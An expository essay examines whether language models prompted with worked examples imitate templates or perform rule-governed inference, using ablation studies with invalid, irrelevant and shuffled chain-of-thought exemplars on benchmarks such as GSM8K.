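# Pattern imitation versus logical inference in language models prompted with worked examples

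## Worked examples in prompts, and what imitation and inference mean

A language model is a computer program that continues a text supplied by the user, called the prompt. If the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one, the model will usually solve the last problem in the same way as the earlier ones. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change the model's behaviour but not its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

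In 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models solve multi-step problems far more often when the examples in the prompt show the working as well as the answer. Researchers still dispute why this helps. Some think the model imitates the examples, while others think the examples trigger inference that the model could already do. "Imitation" and "inference" each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

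### How a model continues a prompt

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. (The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token.) The program appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

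$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the prompt, $M$ is one run of the model, and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop continues until the answer is complete.

One run can do only a limited amount of work, because a model has a fixed number of layers. Only the tokens carry over from one run to the next. (Real systems store some intermediate values to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person may add one word to the board. The person can still finish a long calculation, but only by writing partial results on the board. The board need not show all the work, since the person can take several mental steps before writing a word.

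### Standard prompting and chain-of-thought prompting

An exemplar is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question the model has to answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand for arithmetic problems. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left.

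In standard prompting, the exemplar contains only this question and the answer, 39. In chain-of-thought prompting, it also contains a rationale, meaning the written steps between question and answer. Here, the rationale is that the sisters start with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and eat 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 remain. The model then tends to write its own rationale before answering the new question.

Suppose the new question, also from Wei and colleagues, is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Under standard prompting, the model answers immediately, so it has to do all the arithmetic before writing the number. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it can first write 23 − 20 = 3. The 3 is then in the text, and a later run only has to add 6. When Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with this question and a different exemplar, about tennis balls,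 the model answers 27 under standard prompting and 9, which is correct, under chain-of-thought prompting.

When the exemplars included reasoning steps, the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Both the model and the score have since been superseded, but two of the controls remain useful. In one, the exemplars led the model to write dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, the rationale came after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than standard prompting, so extra tokens alone were not enough, and the steps had to come before the answer, where they could affect it. Wei and colleagues did not claim to have settled whether the network was reasoning.

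In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) later rewrote the rationales in the exemplars so that the steps no longer led to the answer, and most of the gain remained. This raises the question of what the exemplars contribute if their steps don't need to be correct.

### Three things that go by the name of imitation

Wang and colleagues divide a rationale into "bridging objects", the numbers and equations (such as 32 + 42 = 74), and "language templates", the words around them (such as the phrase that introduces a total).

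Copying an exemplar's content means reusing its specific details. A model that did this with the cafeteria question would write about chocolates, or produce 74 or 39 where those numbers don't belong. This is the crudest form of imitation, and it almost always gives a wrong answer because the new question has different numbers.

Copying an exemplar's form means keeping its frame and filling the slots with new material. A strict copy also keeps the operations. Leah's rationale adds the first two numbers and subtracts the third, so a strict copy for the cafeteria problem would compute 23 + 20 = 43, then 43 − 6 = 37, and answer 37. Every sentence would look right. A loose copy keeps only the layout. It restates the amounts, works through them one step at a time, and ends with a sentence that gives the answer. The layout does not determine whether to add or subtract, so a model that copies only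 the layout must get its operations from somewhere else.

Wei and colleagues found that models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical rationales and often scored lower than they did with standard prompting. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. Both PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B wrote what looked like a worked solution, but the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

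A model can also reproduce a procedure it learned in training. A large model is trained on many worked sums before it is given the exemplar about Leah. If it has learned a general way of handling amounts that people pool and then use up, it can apply that procedure to the cafeteria question whether or not the exemplar demonstrates it correctly. This is still imitation in a sense, since the procedure came from text that people wrote, but that text is in the training data rather than the prompt.

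There is some direct evidence for this last sort of imitation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis et al. (2024) estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens had influenced particular answers from two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly separate set of documents. For three simple kinds of mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence answers to other problems of the same kind, and the most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. They conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval. The result makes it likely that the models learned a procedure, but it does not identify one, because the tasks were simple and an estimate of influence does not reveal what computation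 a model performed.

### What counts as rule-governed inference

Rule-governed inference means producing each step from earlier steps by applying a rule that still works when names, numbers and premises change. This definition does not depend on what the process feels like, whether it resembles human thought, or how the model acquired the rule.

In Leah's problem, the rule is to add the two amounts and subtract what the sisters eat, or (a + b) − c. Replacing Leah with Omar, or 32 with 4,718, should not change the operations or their order. A premise that contradicts common knowledge is a harder test. Suppose each chocolate eaten adds one to the pile. The sisters then end with 74 + 35 = 109 chocolates, and a model that always subtracts after the word "eat" will get the answer wrong because it has learned an association with a word instead of a rule about amounts.

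Models can partly pass such tests. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed names and numbers separately in problems from GSM8K. Accuracy stayed much closer to its original level when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Part of a loss like this can come from faulty arithmetic rather than from choosing the wrong steps. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to evaluate the equations PaLM 540B had written, its GSM8K score rose by 1.7 points, so in some cases the model had chosen the right steps but miscalculated.

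The 2024 result is also contested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran the comparison without the four proprietary models and with several wordings of the prompt, including one that asks for a Python function, to test whether the models depended on the exact phrasing. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the 100 problems from which *GSM-Symbolic* generated its variants. It found that distracting context, which had badly hurt earlier models, caused only one of its models, gpt-4o-mini, to collapse. Because results can change with newer models, a model's failure on one of these tests is poor evidence about language models in general.

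*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on arguments with strange premises. The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and the prompt also contained invented evidence for or against the conclusion or the premises. This evidence has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, and the prompt warned that it might be fabricated. But accuracy on valid arguments still rose when the evidence agreed with the conclusion and fell when it disagreed. The models' answers therefore depended on more than whatever rule they were applying.

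In their original study, Wei and colleagues also tested inputs longer than those in the exemplars. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the exemplars used only two-word names. Strictly copying the exemplars would leave no place for a third letter, yet PaLM 540B solved 94.8% of the three-word cases and 63.0% of the four-word cases. If the model had fully mastered the rule, though, accuracy would not have dropped so much with one extra word, so it is best described as following a rule that still works after some changes but becomes less reliable after others.

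The rule does not have to be original. A child who learns column addition, including carrying, by copying a teacher can then add numbers the teacher never wrote down, so the child is both imitating and inferring. A model that reproduces a procedure from its training can also meet the definition of rule-governed inference, if the procedure still works when the problem is changed. Some reproduced procedures do not, such as subtracting whenever the word "eat" appears.

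A step can be both imitation and inference, because "imitation" describes where the step came from and "inference" describes how it changes when its inputs change. Whether the result counts as reasoning is disputed. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that it does, and *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (Shao and Cheng, 2025) argues that it does not. Experiments can test a narrower question, which is whether the steps a model writes follow the exemplar or the new problem.

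### Three accounts and what each predicts

Three accounts compete to explain the gain from exemplars.

- **Template copying:** the model reproduces the surface form of the exemplars and fills in material from the new question.
- **Elicitation:** the exemplars trigger a reasoning ability that the model acquired in earlier training.
- **Task disambiguation:** the exemplars raise the probability that the model gives to the intended task, among all the tasks the prompt allows.

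A little probability shows how they relate. Let $E$ be the exemplars, $q$ the new question, $y$ the model's output, and $t$ any task that the prompt might be posing. Then

$$p(y \mid E, q) = \sum_t p(t \mid E, q)\; p(y \mid t, E, q)$$

This decomposition assumes nothing about how a model works inside. The first factor is the probability of each task given the prompt, and the second is the probability of an output given the task. On the disambiguation account, exemplars change the first factor. On the template-copying account, they change the second, so that altering the steps in $E$ alters the steps in $y$ even though the task is the same. On the elicitation account, training has already made the second factor good for the intended task, and the exemplars only get the model to work in steps when it would otherwise have jumped to an answer.

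These accounts are compatible. Wang and colleagues combine two of them, suggesting that models acquire their reasoning skills in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and that exemplars both elicit those skills and specify an output format. A model could copy Leah's layout and still work out the operations itself. Elicitation and disambiguation can even be the same process. If "solve this in writing" and "give the answer at once" count as different tasks, then triggering step-by-step work means making the first task more probable.

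The accounts disagree about where the correct step 23 − 20 = 3 comes from and whether it would still appear if Leah's rationale were nonsense. An exemplar ablation can test this by damaging one property of the exemplars and measuring the effect on the output. The table shows what each account predicts in its plain form, with template copying in the strict version that keeps the operations.

| Change | Template copying | Elicitation | Task disambiguation |
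|---|---|---|---|
| **Invalid steps:** Leah's rationale computes 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | The model's own steps go wrong in similar ways, and accuracy drops sharply | Small loss; the model's own steps stay valid | Small loss, as long as the exemplar still looks like an arithmetic problem |
| **Irrelevant content:** the rationale concerns someone's hair and uses other numbers | The model's rationale drifts away from its question | Small loss, if the text still triggers work in steps | Large loss; the exemplars now point to a task in which rationale and question are unrelated |
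| **Scrambled order:** the same sentences and numbers, shuffled | The model's steps come out shuffled, and accuracy drops | Small loss | Some loss; the topic still identifies the task, but the order counts against it |
| **No exemplars** | The gain disappears | The gain remains if an instruction or later training triggers the same ability | The gain remains wherever the question is already clear |
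| **A rule unknown from training** | Success only on questions that match the exemplars step for step | Failure; there is no ability to trigger | Failure; the intended task is not among the candidates |
| **A question with two readings** | The model repeats the exemplars' operations where the wording matches | The exemplars do not affect the choice of reading | The model shifts to the exemplars' reading, even when the wording differs |

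The first row does not rule out a loose version of template copying, in which models copy only the layout. The invalid version of Leah's rationale has the same layout as the valid one, so this view is compatible with valid output from invalid exemplars. But the correct operations must then come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is an ability from earlier training, as the elicitation account holds.

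Newer models already provide evidence for the row without exemplars. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark, always with an instruction to reason step by step. For strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, adding exemplars did not reliably improve results over the instruction alone. Exemplars at first seemed to help on GSM8K, but much of the apparent gain came from a scoring error. The usual script took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without exemplars often put their answer inside a marked box, which the script misread. Exemplars had mainly taught the models to end their output in a format the script could parse. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, exemplars still helped older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B.

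Strong models perform well with no template in the prompt, which counts against template copying as an account of what they do. This result cannot show whether worked examples elicit an ability the model already has or clarify which task is meant, because a school arithmetic problem with an explicit instruction leaves little doubt about the task. It also limits what exemplar ablations can show, because damaging the examples is informative only if the model was using them.

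The row on unknown rules depends on the difference between task recognition, which is identifying a task already known from training, and task learning, which is acquiring a new input-output rule from the prompt. Suppose the exemplars define a made-up operation, ◇, that doubles the first number and subtracts the second, so that 32 ◇ 42 equals 22. If a model then used ◇ correctly inside longer problems of a different shape, none of the three accounts would cover this in its plain form. But doubling and subtracting are both familiar, so a defender of elicitation can always reply that the model combined old abilities, and it is hard to construct a rule with no familiar parts.

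Ambiguous questions are the best way to separate elicitation from disambiguation. Leah's problem would be ambiguous if it said that she and her sister "ate 15". That would leave 59 chocolates if they ate 15 between them, or 44 if they ate 15 each. A model that can do one of these easy calculations can also do the other, so it doesn't need exemplars to elicit the ability. If exemplars that consistently use the "each" reading change the model's answer from 59 to 44, they have changed which question it answers. Template copying would produce the same change when the new problem closely resembles the exemplars, so the test needs exemplars about something else, such as two drivers who each pay a toll, with different wording and a different sequence of operations.

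## What follows when invalid examples still work

If a model strictly copies its exemplars, invalid steps in the prompt should produce invalid steps in the output. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained to follow instructions and since replaced by newer ones. Invalid exemplars still worked. This supports the claim that the model did not learn to reason from those exemplars, but it is not enough on its own to show that the model does not reason.

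### Writing the invalid exemplars

Wang and colleagues randomly drew 800 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Their prompt contained eight exemplars, lightly edited from those of Wei and colleagues. To make an exemplar invalid, they kept the opening sentences, which only restate facts from the question, and rewrote the rest by hand. For the exemplar about Leah's chocolates, the valid and invalid versions read roughly as follows.

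- **Valid:** The sisters have 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates, so 74 − 35 = 39 remain.
- **Invalid:** Leah starts with 32 chocolates and her sister with 42, so the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They eat 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 remain. The answer is 39.

In the invalid version, the difference between the two piles is irrelevant to the question, adding the eaten chocolates to it makes no sense, and the 6 is unexplained. The other seven exemplars are just as bad. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The invalid rationale subtracts the number of bagels from the dollars, divides by the price, and adds 2 to get the correct answer of $8.

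The arithmetic in the invalid rationales is all correct, however. For example, 42 − 32 is 10, and 45 − 6 is 39. Seven of the eight rationales also end in the correct answer. The exception is a problem in which Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 and then 2. Its rationale ends at 37 instead of 33.

### How much of the gain remained

The model answered 15.4% of the questions correctly with standard prompting, 48.5% with valid rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, since 39.5 / 48.5 is 81%. That measure is generous, because the model solves some questions without any rationale. Standard prompting would itself score 15.4 / 48.5, or 32%. A better measure is the share of the gain over standard prompting that survives:

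$$\frac{A_{\text{invalid}} - A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{valid}} - A_{\text{standard}}} = \frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} = \frac{24.1}{33.1} \approx 73\%$$

Wang and colleagues also scored the model's rationales by checking them for the intermediate numbers in GSM8K's reference solutions. This score fell from 48.3 with valid exemplars to 43.9 with invalid ones, so it kept 91% of its value. The 91% is not comparable with the 73%, because standard prompting produces no rationales to score and so gives no baseline for calculating how much of a gain was retained.

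On 196 of the 800 questions, one prompt succeeded and the other failed. The prompt with valid exemplars succeeded on 134 of these, and the prompt with invalid exemplars succeeded on 62. The difference of 72 questions is 9% of 800, which matches the gap between 48.5% and 39.5%. If validity made no difference, each of the 196 questions would be equally likely to favor either prompt. We would then expect each prompt to succeed on 98 of them, with a standard deviation of √196 / 2 = 7. The actual count of 134 is more than five standard deviations above 98, and chance alone would produce so uneven a split less than once in a million tries.

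Wang and colleagues interpret the same counts differently. Because the invalid prompt got a sizeable portion of the 196 right, they see "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the two prompts. This is plausible for the kinds of mistakes the model made. They examined 20 questions that only the valid prompt got right and 20 that only the invalid prompt got right. In each group, a fifth of the errors were miscalculations and most of the rest were misreadings of the question, though samples of 20 would only reveal a large difference. The loss from using invalid examples was also similar for easy and hard problems.

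But the claim is wrong about how often the model made mistakes. When Wang and colleagues edited the original exemplars but kept them valid, accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 48.5%. Making them invalid lowered accuracy by 9 points. Invalidity may not have caused the whole loss, since they wrote only one set of invalid arithmetic exemplars, and quirks such as the unexplained 6 could explain some of it. Still, the difference between the prompts is real, though much smaller than the gain from including rationales at all.

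### What the model copied and what it ignored

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Wang and colleagues also read the rationales it wrote. When the model answered correctly after seeing eight invalid exemplars, it had almost always used valid steps. Overall, its rationales looked just like those it wrote after valid exemplars.

Other changes to the examples reduced accuracy much more. Wang and colleagues also took the valid examples and either made the numbers or the wording irrelevant to the question, or shuffled the order of the numbers or the wording. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K after each change, with the share of the gain that remained.

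| Exemplars | Leah's rationale | Accuracy | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Unchanged | 48.5% | 100% |
| Invalid steps | Subtracts the piles, then adds what the sisters ate | 39.5% | 73% |
| Numbers out of order | Gives Leah 74 chocolates at the start | 35.8% | 62% |
| Irrelevant wording | Concerns Patricia's hair, but with Leah's numbers | 32.8% | 53% |
| Irrelevant numbers | Concerns Leah's chocolates, but starts from 19 and 31 | 27.5% | 37% |
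| Wording out of order | Has the sisters eat before it gives the starting amounts | 25.8% | 31% |
| Numbers and wording out of order | Combines both kinds of shuffling | 23.1% | 23% |
| Standard prompting | None | 15.4% | 0% |
| Irrelevant numbers and wording | Concerns Patricia's hair, with other numbers | 11.0% | −13% |

The model did worse with fully irrelevant exemplars than with no rationales. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs and found irrelevant rationales in 15. Many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the researchers suspect are common in the mathematical parts of the training data. When they shuffled the wording in the exemplars, 14 of 20 outputs had shuffled wording too.

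So the model copied irrelevant and out-of-order steps from the examples, but not their invalid reasoning. This is evidence against the strict version of template copying, but it fits the loose version, in which the model copies only the layout. The layout of a valid rationale includes using the question's own numbers and introducing amounts before combining them.

A less interesting explanation for part of this pattern is that a model can only copy what its exemplars have in common. Every irrelevant exemplar departs from its question, so the model can copy that. But the invalid exemplars share no wrong procedure. The one about Leah takes a difference, adds, and subtracts 6. Another adds Jason's original 20 lollipops to the 12 he has left after giving some away, then divides by 4. It isn't clear what a model would do if it tried to copy both. A harder test would use exemplars that all make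 the same mistake, such as adding the amount people eat instead of subtracting it, to see whether the model repeats it.

The prompt also didn't tell the model that anything was wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a valid rationale for each exemplar, followed by a bad one labelled as wrong. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with valid rationales alone to 76.0% when the bad ones had invalid steps, and to 80.2% when they had irrelevant wording. They did not test a second valid rationale in place of the bad one, so the model may have benefited from the contrast or from having more worked text.

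### How the result varies with training

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. PaLM, which had received no instruction training, kept 76% of its gain when the exemplars were invalid, so the effect does not depend on such training. Text-davinci-003, a later version of the original test model, kept 92%. With fully irrelevant exemplars, both models dropped to about 16% accuracy, close to their scores with standard prompting.

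Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic problems with written rationales, behaved differently. It scored 21.8% with standard prompting, 63.8% with valid rationales, 64.4% with invalid ones, and 64.5% with rationales about the wrong subject and the wrong numbers. Adding rationales nearly tripled its accuracy, but their content made almost no difference. This closely fits the elicitation account, since the exemplars only had to get Flan-PaLM to work in steps instead of answering at once, and it had learned how to do the steps in earlier training.

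The original GPT-3 is a possible case at the other extreme. It is as large as text-davinci-002 but had no instruction training. In preliminary trials, Wang and colleagues found that valid rationales gave it little advantage over standard prompting, as would be expected if the model had little ability for the examples to trigger. However, *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a gain for the same kind of model on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 26.0%. The benefit to GPT-3 therefore seems to have been smaller and to have depended on the set-up.

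The more prior training these models had on a task, the less they generally depended on the exemplars' content. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also note that a model that relies so heavily on what it learned in training may ignore unusual information in the prompt, even when that information defines the task.

### Harder tasks

Critics objected that results from a few fairly easy tasks might not generalise. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore used BIG-Bench Hard in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. This benchmark has 23 tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater, ranging from evaluating logical expressions to working out dates. The researchers tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained largely on program code. For each task, they wrote three exemplars in three versions (answer only, valid rationale and invalid rationale) and tested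 each version on about 200 to 250 questions.

In one exemplar, the task is to evaluate "not (not not True)". Each "not" reverses the value, so three of them turn True into False. The invalid rationale removes one "not" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, removes another "by the same logic", and ends with "not True", which is False. The answer is still correct because removing two "not"s reverses the value twice. All the invalid exemplars reach correct answers, often because one error cancels another in this way.

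On average, prompts with valid rationales scored highest, those with invalid rationales scored slightly lower, and both beat prompts with answers alone. The paper shows these averages in a chart without exact values, so it gives no precise figure to compare with the 73% on GSM8K. Results varied a great deal by task, and no type of prompt did best on all of them. Most of the average gain from valid rationales came from algorithmic tasks, while on some language tasks they helped little or hurt performance. Validity may therefore have mattered on some tasks even though the average difference was small.

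Schaeffer and colleagues call the reasoning in their invalid exemplars completely illogical, which is too strong. The rationale about "not" is well organised apart from two bad steps. It states the correct order of operations, simplifies the expression from the inside out, and evaluates the last step correctly. This makes it easier to believe that the invalid exemplars worked, but it also means they showed the model a lot of sound procedure.

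They also found that published exemplars for at least three of the tasks already contained errors, which the original authors confirmed. Earlier measurements of the benefits of valid rationales had therefore used some that were flawed. In one exemplar, −41 became −61 partway through a calculation, and the rationale then gave −61 × −3 as 123, the correct product of −41 and −3. Another error was only a misspelled name.

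### The argument, premise by premise

People often cite these experiments to support the view that language models only seem to reason. The full argument has five lines.

1. Models kept most of the gain from exemplars when the steps in the exemplars were invalid.
2. If a model had learned how to reason from those steps, invalid steps would have taught it to reason badly.
3. So the models did not learn how to reason from the exemplars.
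4. The models have no other source of reasoning.
5. So the models do not reason.

The experiments establish line 1 for the models and tasks tested. Line 2 is reasonable if "how to reason" is read carefully. A model could learn something useful about reasoning from Leah's invalid rationale, which is to write out intermediate results before answering, and it could learn this equally well from the valid one. But it can't learn from the invalid rationale which operation to use and when. Line 3 is therefore well supported if it means that text-davinci-002 got its choice of operations mostly from somewhere other than the examples. "Mostly" is needed because the model lost 27% of the gain when the rationales were invalid.

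Line 4 is the weak point, because none of the experiments tests it and the outputs count against it. Given an exemplar stating that 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39 chocolates, the model still solved new problems by valid steps. Those steps must have come from somewhere other than the exemplars, and Wang and colleagues suggest pretraining. For Flan-PaLM, one known source was further training on written rationales. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) notes that models can also work in steps when the prompt contains only an instruction to do so.

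The evidence for line 3 is also evidence against line 4, because the less the bad steps in the prompt affected the model's output, the more the model must have relied on something it had before the prompt.

Someone could still defend line 5 with a different argument. *Position* (2025) argues that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, produces plausible text whether or not the reasoning is valid, so its valid conclusions are by-products. According to the paper, a base model given the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner" would conclude that Ann had lunch, using the same internal components that produce valid conclusions elsewhere. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Sam may have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

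If models reliably did this, they would fail the test for rule-governed inference, because their conclusions would not change when the logic of the premises did. But that is a separate claim that needs its own experiments, and invalid exemplars provide no evidence for it. The argument also does not directly apply to text-davinci-002 or Flan-PaLM, since both had training beyond pretraining.

### What the invalid exemplars left intact

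Line 3 also faces objections, because the invalid exemplars still had correct premises and relevant content, they nearly always ended in correct answers, and the tasks were familiar from training.

The objection about premises and relevance is correct, but it changes little. The irrelevant exemplars show that the model did need rationales that stayed on the subject. However, restating that Leah has 32 chocolates is not an inference, and it gives no hint that the next step is to add. So the relevant content helps to explain why the model stuck to its question. It doesn't explain how the model found the right operations. (The experiment also exaggerates the effect of relevance a little. Changing Leah's numbers to 19, 31 and 29 changes the final answer to 21, so those exemplars had wrong answers too.)

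The correct answers are a more serious problem because a model could in principle ignore a bad rationale and work out the method from the question and answer alone. Ye and colleagues tested examples with wrong steps and wrong answers. In their version of Leah's problem, 32 + 42 = 62 and 62 − 35 = 27, so the answer is 27. They also tested examples that left intermediate results blank but kept the correct answer, and examples that removed all the words around the equations. Their tasks included GSM8K and joining the last letters of two words. The table gives the accuracies they reported for the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

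| Exemplars | Last letters, GPT-3 | Last letters, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K, GPT-3 | GSM8K, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 8.5% | 16.0% | 7.5% | 26.5% |
| Valid rationale | 59.0% | 100% | 26.0% | 57.5% |
| Wrong steps and wrong answer | 53.0% | 99.5% | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| First results blank, correct answer | 16.0% | 100% | 21.0% | 29.5% |
| No words | 15.0% | 100% | 19.5% | 45.5% |

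On the last-letter task, incorrect exemplars worked almost as well as correct ones. One gave the last letters of "Bill Gates" as y and e, and the answer as "ye". With incorrect exemplars on GSM8K, GPT-3 kept about half of its gain over standard prompting, but text-davinci-002 scored 10 points below it.

That last result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that the same model kept 73% of its gain on the same benchmark, possibly because the two groups damaged different parts of the examples. Ye and colleagues kept the operations right but made the sums false, while Wang and colleagues used wrong operations with true sums. Perhaps the model supplied its own operations in both cases, but false sums in the prompt made it more likely to write false sums itself. The wrong answers could also be responsible, since Ye and colleagues changed the sums and the answers together.

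Worked examples can still help when some of them end in the wrong answer. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that take more than one step to answer, such as naming someone's grandchild. Two of their four invalid exemplars ended in the wrong answer. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 20.6 with standard prompting, 45.2 with valid rationales and 39.4 with invalid ones, so invalid rationales produced 76% of the gain that valid ones did.

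Correct answers in the examples are not enough either. When Ye and colleagues replaced the intermediate total in Leah's problem, 74, with a blank but kept the answer 39, text-davinci-002 retained only 10% of its gain on GSM8K. This is probably because it left blanks in its own rationales, and so had no written total to use in the next step. The GSM8K results support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models follow the steps in their exemplars to some extent, rather than just responding to a trigger.

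The objection that most limits line 3 is that the tasks are familiar. Wang and colleagues raise it themselves and restrict their conclusion to the tasks they tested. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) included a less familiar task, addition in base 9. Columns in base 9 carry at nine, so a column that adds up to 13 leaves a 4 and carries 1. In one exemplar, 86 + 57 comes to 154. Zhou and colleagues inserted misleading steps such as "13 + 8 = 21" between the correct ones but left the questions and answers correct.

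With no exemplars, GPT-3.5 solved 7.2% of the problems. Three clean exemplars raised this to 46.4%. Adding two misleading steps to each rationale reduced it to 23.2%, four to 10.1%, and six to 6.0%, no better than with no exemplars. Irrelevant text explains some of this drop, but not most of it. When Zhou and colleagues instead inserted about as many true but irrelevant statements, such as a list of the oceans, the model still solved 26.6%. Google's Gemini-Pro fell even further, by 66.8 points from 88.0%, with a medium number of misleading steps.

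In another experiment, they shuffled the clean rationales among the three exemplars, so that each question came with the working for a different sum. GPT-3.5 still solved 34.5% of the problems, keeping 70% of the gain. A correct demonstration of base-9 addition was much more useful than a corrupted one, even when it was attached to the wrong question.

Familiarity does not fully explain these results. When translating commands into sequences of actions, a task models also do badly without exemplars, GPT-3.5 kept 58% of its gain even with the most misleading steps. On a task about family relations, which should be familiar, such steps reduced its accuracy from 45.7% to 28.3%, below the 40.0% it achieved with no exemplars. The base-9 result also has another possible explanation, because the inserted sums are ordinary base-10 arithmetic and may have pushed the model back towards calculating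 in base 10.

Even so, line 3 does not safely generalize from school arithmetic to every task. With Leah's chocolates, the model could ignore the demonstrated steps because it already had a better method. In base 9, GPT-3.5 did badly without a demonstration and well only with a sound one, so it was probably taking at least part of the procedure from the prompt.

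## The view that models copy the template

The invalid exemplars about Leah's chocolates and Jason's lollipops did not share a wrong procedure, so the model had no single mistake to copy. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, used exemplars that all had the same flaw, and on one task the model reproduced it.

Their explanation of why rationales help is the best-known version of the template-copying view. They argue that a rationale shows the model what to reproduce in its output, rather than teaching it how to solve the task. The model then writes sentences that resemble the ones found around correct answers. They also allow that knowledge from training plays some part.

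### Changing one component at a time

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh divided a rationale into symbols, patterns and text. In arithmetic, the symbols are the numbers, the patterns are the equations, and the text is everything else. They changed one component of the worked examples at a time and measured accuracy. If accuracy barely changed, the model wasn't relying on the details of that component.

Their prompt also includes Leah's problem. In the version with Greek letters, she has α chocolates and her sister has β, so together they have α + β = π. After they eat λ, the answer is π − λ = μ. In another exemplar, Shawn has 5 toys and gets 2 from each parent, so he has 5 + 4 = 9. The version with wrong equations gives 5 + 4 = 7.

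A second task was to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The rationale gives the player's sport and then the sport the action belongs to, and the answer is yes if they match. In the version with wrong patterns, the rationale gives soccer as both.

The table gives results for PaLM-62B, a smaller version of the Google model that Wei and colleagues used. Most of the results are averages over three runs with the exemplars in different orders.

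| Exemplars | Arithmetic version | GSM8K | Sports version | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | No rationale | 10.11% | No rationale | 71.08% |
| Unchanged rationales | 5 + 4 = 9 | 27.37% | Murray plays basketball | 93.67% |
| Placeholders | Greek letters for numbers | 25.70% | "ACTIVITY" for the action | 92.11% |
| Wrong patterns | 5 + 4 = 7 | 24.39% | Murray plays soccer | 46.02% |
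| No patterns | Words without equations | 21.46% | Rationales in mixed formats | 79.01% |
| Patterns only | 32 + 42 − 35 = 39 | 10.01% | "Both are a part of the same sport" | 74.13% |
| Other names and objects | Cookies instead of toys | 16.60% | A stranger juggles paper cups | 69.18% |
| Unusual word order | "With 5 toys, Shawn started" | 23.22% | "A basketball player Jamal Murray is" | 68.26% |

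Newer models score much higher, but these results still show which changes mattered. On GSM8K, replacing the numbers in the examples with Greek letters preserved 90% of the gain over standard prompting, and using wrong equations preserved 83%. Deleting the numbers reduced accuracy to 11.98%. Apparently, the examples needed something in each number's place, but it made little difference what it was. Shorter rationales worked about as well as the originals on the sports task and better on a task about dates.

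To get a rough look inside the model, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh compared the weight it gave each token in prompts with numbers and in prompts with Greek letters. The weights were nearly the same, but that doesn't establish that the model did the same computation.

The result for equations alone is harder to interpret because those exemplars put the whole solution on one line, which removed the intermediate total along with the words. One test question asked how much a crocodile that grows 8 inches in 4 years will grow in 13 years. When prompted with full rationales, the model worked out 2 inches a year and answered 26. When prompted with equations alone, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104. The lack of either the words or the intermediate step could explain this error.

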